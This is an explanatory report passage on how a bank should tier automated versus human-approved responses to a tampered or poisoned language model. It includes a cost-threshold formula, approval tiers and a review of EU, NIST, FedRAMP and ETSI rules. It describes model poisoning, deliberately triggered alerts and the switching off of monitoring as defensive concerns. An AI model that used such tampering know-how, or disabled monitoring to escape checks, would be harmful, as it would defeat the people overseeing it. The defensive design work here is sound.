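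But slowness is often not the main problem. At Hugging Face, a phone call to the person on duty could have saved many hours without giving software any new powers, and Canale's faster arrangement contained fewer attacks because it also dismissed alerts about real attacks. These cases are good reasons to fix alerting and triage first, but they don't justify requiring a person to approve the isolation of one server once a good alert exists.

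The best argument for prior approval is that a person can find out things the software has no record of. An analyst can phone an engineer and learn that a suspicious change was an urgent repair. Without this information, software may make the same mistake on every server it controls, as SentinelOne's control system did when it restored outdated network settings.

A reviewer needs time and evidence to use this advantage, and may have neither at 03:00. Reviewers also approve actions out of habit. If the action affects only one server, the analyst can make the same phone call afterwards and put the server back. Waiting for a person is most useful when a later call couldn't repair the damage, for example after the software had stopped the whole service or deleted evidence.

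### A simple rule

The bank can compare the two kinds of mistake with a short calculation. It is an illustration, and all the amounts are invented. Let:

- p be the chance that the alert is real
- L be the loss for each minute that a real attack continues
- d be the number of minutes a review takes
- C be the cost of taking the action wrongly

If the bank waits and the attack is real, it loses L × d. If it acts at once and the alert is false, it loses C. When the attack is real, the bank pays for the disruption either way, now or after the review, so that cost drops out. Acting at once is cheaper on average if:

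p × L × d > (1 − p) × C

Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which the bank should act without waiting:

threshold = C / (C + L × d)

Suppose an altered model costs the bank $1,000 a minute and a review takes 30 minutes, so that L × d is $30,000.

| Action | Cost if wrongful (C) | Act at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one server | $500 | 2% |
| Lock an administrator's account | $5,000 | 14% |
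| Cut the model off from payments and customer records | $20,000 | 40% |
| Roll back all servers | $50,000 | 63% |
| Stop the whole service | $300,000 | 91% |

The value of p must account for how rare attacks are. A language model's stated confidence can't be used as p, since Canale's small model gave 90% for every answer. In the earlier example of a stolen account, a login from a new network raised the chance of an intrusion to only 0.06%, which doesn't justify any of these actions. The login and an unapproved configuration change together raise it to about 15%, which is enough to isolate the server and just enough to lock the account.

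Adding the first use of a password file raised the chance to 94% if the three events were independent, but to only 42% if they tended to occur together for harmless reasons. Isolating the server is right at either estimate, but stopping the service is right only at 94% and would be a serious mistake at 42%. The decision to take the more disruptive action therefore depends on whether the events are independent, which is the least certain part of the calculation.

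A low threshold can also produce many wrongful actions. At the error rates in Canale's simulation, automatic containment would stop only about one attack a month at a bank that is attacked once a week. It would also make about 60 wrongful isolations a month, disrupting somebody's work about twice a day. At $500 each, those mistakes would cost the bank $30,000 a month, the same amount it would save by stopping one attack half an hour sooner.

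For expensive actions, a veto is a middle option between waiting for approval and acting at once. Suppose an analyst has a 90% chance of reaching a verdict within 15 minutes, although the average review takes 30 because a few calls go unanswered for hours. If the system stops the service after 15 minutes unless the analyst vetoes it, a real attack costs the bank $15,000, and a false alert costs an average of $30,000 because one in ten leads to a wrongful shutdown. The veto is the cheapest choice when p is between 67% and 95%. Below that range the bank should wait for approval, and above it the bank should act at once.

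### How far the rule can be trusted

The rule assumes that the reviewer is right, the action works, and the bank knows the costs. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters.

| Assumption | Threshold for isolating one server | Threshold for stopping the service |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.6% | 91% |
| The reviewer misses one real attack in ten, at $300,000 each | 0.9% | 84% |
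| The action stops only half of attacks | 3.2% | 95% |
| An attack costs $10,000 a minute | 0.2% | 50% |
| An attack costs $100 a minute | 14% | 99% |

Waiting is less attractive when the reviewer misses attacks, though that reviewer could also mistakenly lift an automatic shutdown during a real attack. Waiting is more attractive when the action often fails, because the bank still bears the disruption but gets less protection. The loss per minute matters most, and the bank may know it only to within a factor of ten. Across that range, the threshold for isolating one server stays below 15%, so the bank can automate that step without precise figures. The threshold for stopping the service varies from 50% to 99%.

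The rule also treats C, the cost of a wrongful shutdown, as fixed, but a wrongful shutdown usually lasts until a person ends it. At $10,000 a minute, C is $300,000 only if the review takes 30 minutes. Suppose nobody responds for 39 hours, as long as the agents held administrator rights at Hugging Face. With C fixed at $300,000, the threshold falls to 11%, and the software would stop the service on weak evidence when nobody could restart it. If C grows in proportion to the delay, as the expected damage from waiting does, the threshold stays at 91%.

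Irreversible actions need different treatment, because later review can't correct them. A reversible action usually gives the same protection. Once a playbook has quarantined a suspect file, the bank loses nothing by keeping it another day. L is then zero, and the formula gives a threshold of C / C, or 100%. Software should therefore never delete the file on its own, however strong the evidence.

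Attackers who trigger alerts on purpose are a more serious problem for the rule, because they choose which alerts the bank receives. In the earlier example, an intruder changes one byte on every server, so every alert is real and p is 100%. The rule would then stop the service, although the altered model is doing almost no damage. An accurate detector can't prevent this, so the hourly limit on removing servers has to apply whatever the value of p.

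### Tiers for the bank's model

The bank can turn the rule into a short list that its analysts agree on before an incident.

| Who decides | Actions | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Software acts, and a person reviews it afterwards | Refuse to load an unverified file; isolate up to three servers an hour; freeze releases; end one user's session | The action stays in place and the system keeps calling |
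| Software acts after 15 minutes unless a person objects | Lock an administrator's account; cut the model off from payments and customer records | The action goes ahead |
| One authorised person approves first | Isolate more servers; roll back all servers; stop the whole service; return a server to use | Nothing more happens, and the earlier measures stay in place |
| Two people approve first | Approve a new baseline; switch off monitoring; delete evidence; change a playbook or its limits | Nothing changes |

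For stopping the service, these tiers are stricter than the calculation, which would sometimes let the system act immediately or act unless a person vetoes it. This is because an attacker could provoke a shutdown, and one unanswered call could leave customers without the service all weekend. If nobody answers, the system could instead cut the model off from payments and customer records, which would be less disruptive. The model could still answer general questions, and an intruder who had altered it could do much less harm.

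A wrongful shutdown is expensive, but everyone notices it within minutes, so one approval is enough. The two-person tier is for actions where a mistake would be hard to notice or undo. The clearest example is approving a new baseline, the set of hashes that the bank treats as correct. If an analyst wrongly accepts an altered file as the baseline, that file will pass every later scan. Neither approver should be the engineer who made the change. Approval can usually wait until Monday with little harm, because the old model can keep running.

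Restoring service after an incident can let the intruder back in. Software can safely add a replacement server built from a known-good image, because the software can verify the result. A person should reconnect the original server only after seeing how the intruder got in and why they can't return. Megas and colleagues advise testing backups of models for poisoning before using them, then confirming that the restored system performs as expected before declaring the incident over.

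Engineers sometimes have good reason to switch off monitoring, for instance when a faulty scanner is slowing every server, but an intruder would also want it off. The bank can allow a pause that covers only the affected servers, ends automatically after an hour, and sends a separate system a notice that nobody can suppress. No playbook or language model should have permission to start a pause.

The bank should also decide in advance whom to call before concluding that nobody is available to approve an action. After the three analysts, the call list should end with a manager outside the security team. Without a final name, an incident can wait indefinitely for approval while everyone assumes that someone else is handling it.

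### What the law requires

None of the main official texts since the NSA guidance of April 2024 gives operators a list like this one. Some of these texts are binding on certain organisations, and others are advice.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has the clearest legal duties on human oversight, but they cover only systems it classes as high-risk. That class normally includes a model that assesses people's creditworthiness, but not a chatbot that answers general questions about a bank's services. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or have them developed, to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output, and halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure. The article requires two people to confirm a result only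 for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces.

The duties in Article 14 concern the high-risk system's own work, such as credit assessments. They require that a person can stop the model, but not that software must have a person's approval before stopping it. A playbook that isolates a tampered server without approval is therefore compatible with the article.

Article 15 deals more directly with tampering. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoned training data or pre-trained models. The article lists backups and fail-safe plans as possible ways to make a system robust, but the provider chooses how to respond.

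Neither article applies to high-risk systems yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery. A bank that buys a credit model instead of developing one will have a separate duty to assign oversight of the model to people with the necessary training and authority.

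In the United States, cloud companies that sell to federal agencies generally need approval from a programme called FedRAMP, which selects its requirements from NIST's catalogue of security controls. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)* lists a control that requires a company to detect unauthorised changes to software and information, then take actions it has defined. A stricter version requires an automatic response, such as a shutdown or restart, but applies only in Class D, which has the most controls of the three classes listed.

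Even the stricter version allows for human approval. myctrl.tools' *SI-7(5) Automated Response To Integrity Violations*, an unofficial copy of the control, includes NIST's explanation that an automatic response might reverse the change, halt the system or trigger an alert. A company could therefore automate only the alert and let a person decide what to do next. Another control requires the "least-disruptive actions" after a suspicious event, but none of the three FedRAMP classes includes it. Tenable's *Automated Response to Suspicious Events* reproduces an older version of that control, which lists requesting a human response as an example of such an action.

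FedRAMP's *Incident Response* includes one NIST control for keeping the business running during an incident and another for disabling a system automatically. According to a copy of NIST's explanation in *IR-4 Incident Handling*, organisations should consider whether the two conflict. As for who can switch off monitoring, a control in FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* requires each organisation to decide for itself which individuals and roles have access to security functions.

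### What the standards advise

EN 304 223, published by the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. TelecomTV's *ETSI releases world-leading standard for securing AI* reports that national standards organisations approved it by vote, which gives it more authority than ETSI's earlier specification but doesn't make it law. Estonia's catalogue lists ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) as valid from 31 December 2025, with no linked directive or regulation, so an operator shouldn't assume that following the standard satisfies Article 15.

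The new standard builds on that specification, which ETSI (2025) describes as 13 principles divided into 72 more detailed ones. UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* lists "enable human responsibility" for AI systems as one of the 13. That principle is so broad that it could support having a person approve an action beforehand, veto it or review it afterwards.

NIST is adapting its security controls to AI through "overlays", which select and adjust controls for a particular use. An outline for discussion from NIST (2026) assumes that the usual controls for a moderate-risk system are already in place, and proposes adding automatic responses to unauthorised changes and procedures for failing safely. The outline also warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a model's behaviour, which is a good reason to require approval for even a small change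 to a baseline.

The outline covers only predictive AI, such as a system that forecasts machine failures or screens job applicants. A bank running a language model would need the overlay for generative AI, which NIST plans to publish separately. NIST intended to release the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. In early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed nothing newer than the January outline. (NIST gave the project this name in October, after an executive order required US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".) NIST says organisations won't be required to use the overlays, even when they are final.

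The Cyber AI Profile is also voluntary and unfinished. NIST planned to follow the December 2025 draft with a fuller one in 2026, but in mid-November the renamed project's page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed its status as reviewing comments.

The draft supports both automation and human review but doesn't specify when one should take precedence over the other. Megas and colleagues recommend automatic blocking and isolation of systems, and want organisations to be able to remove a compromised AI agent's privileges quickly. They also recommend that people check the actions of AI-based defences and correct incidents that the AI has misclassified. They tell organisations to define triggers for rollback but don't suggest any.

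They are more specific about incident notifications. An organisation should set criteria for which ones software may send by itself and which a person must read first, for example because they have legal consequences. The bank needs the same kind of written criteria for isolating servers, restoring them and stopping the service.
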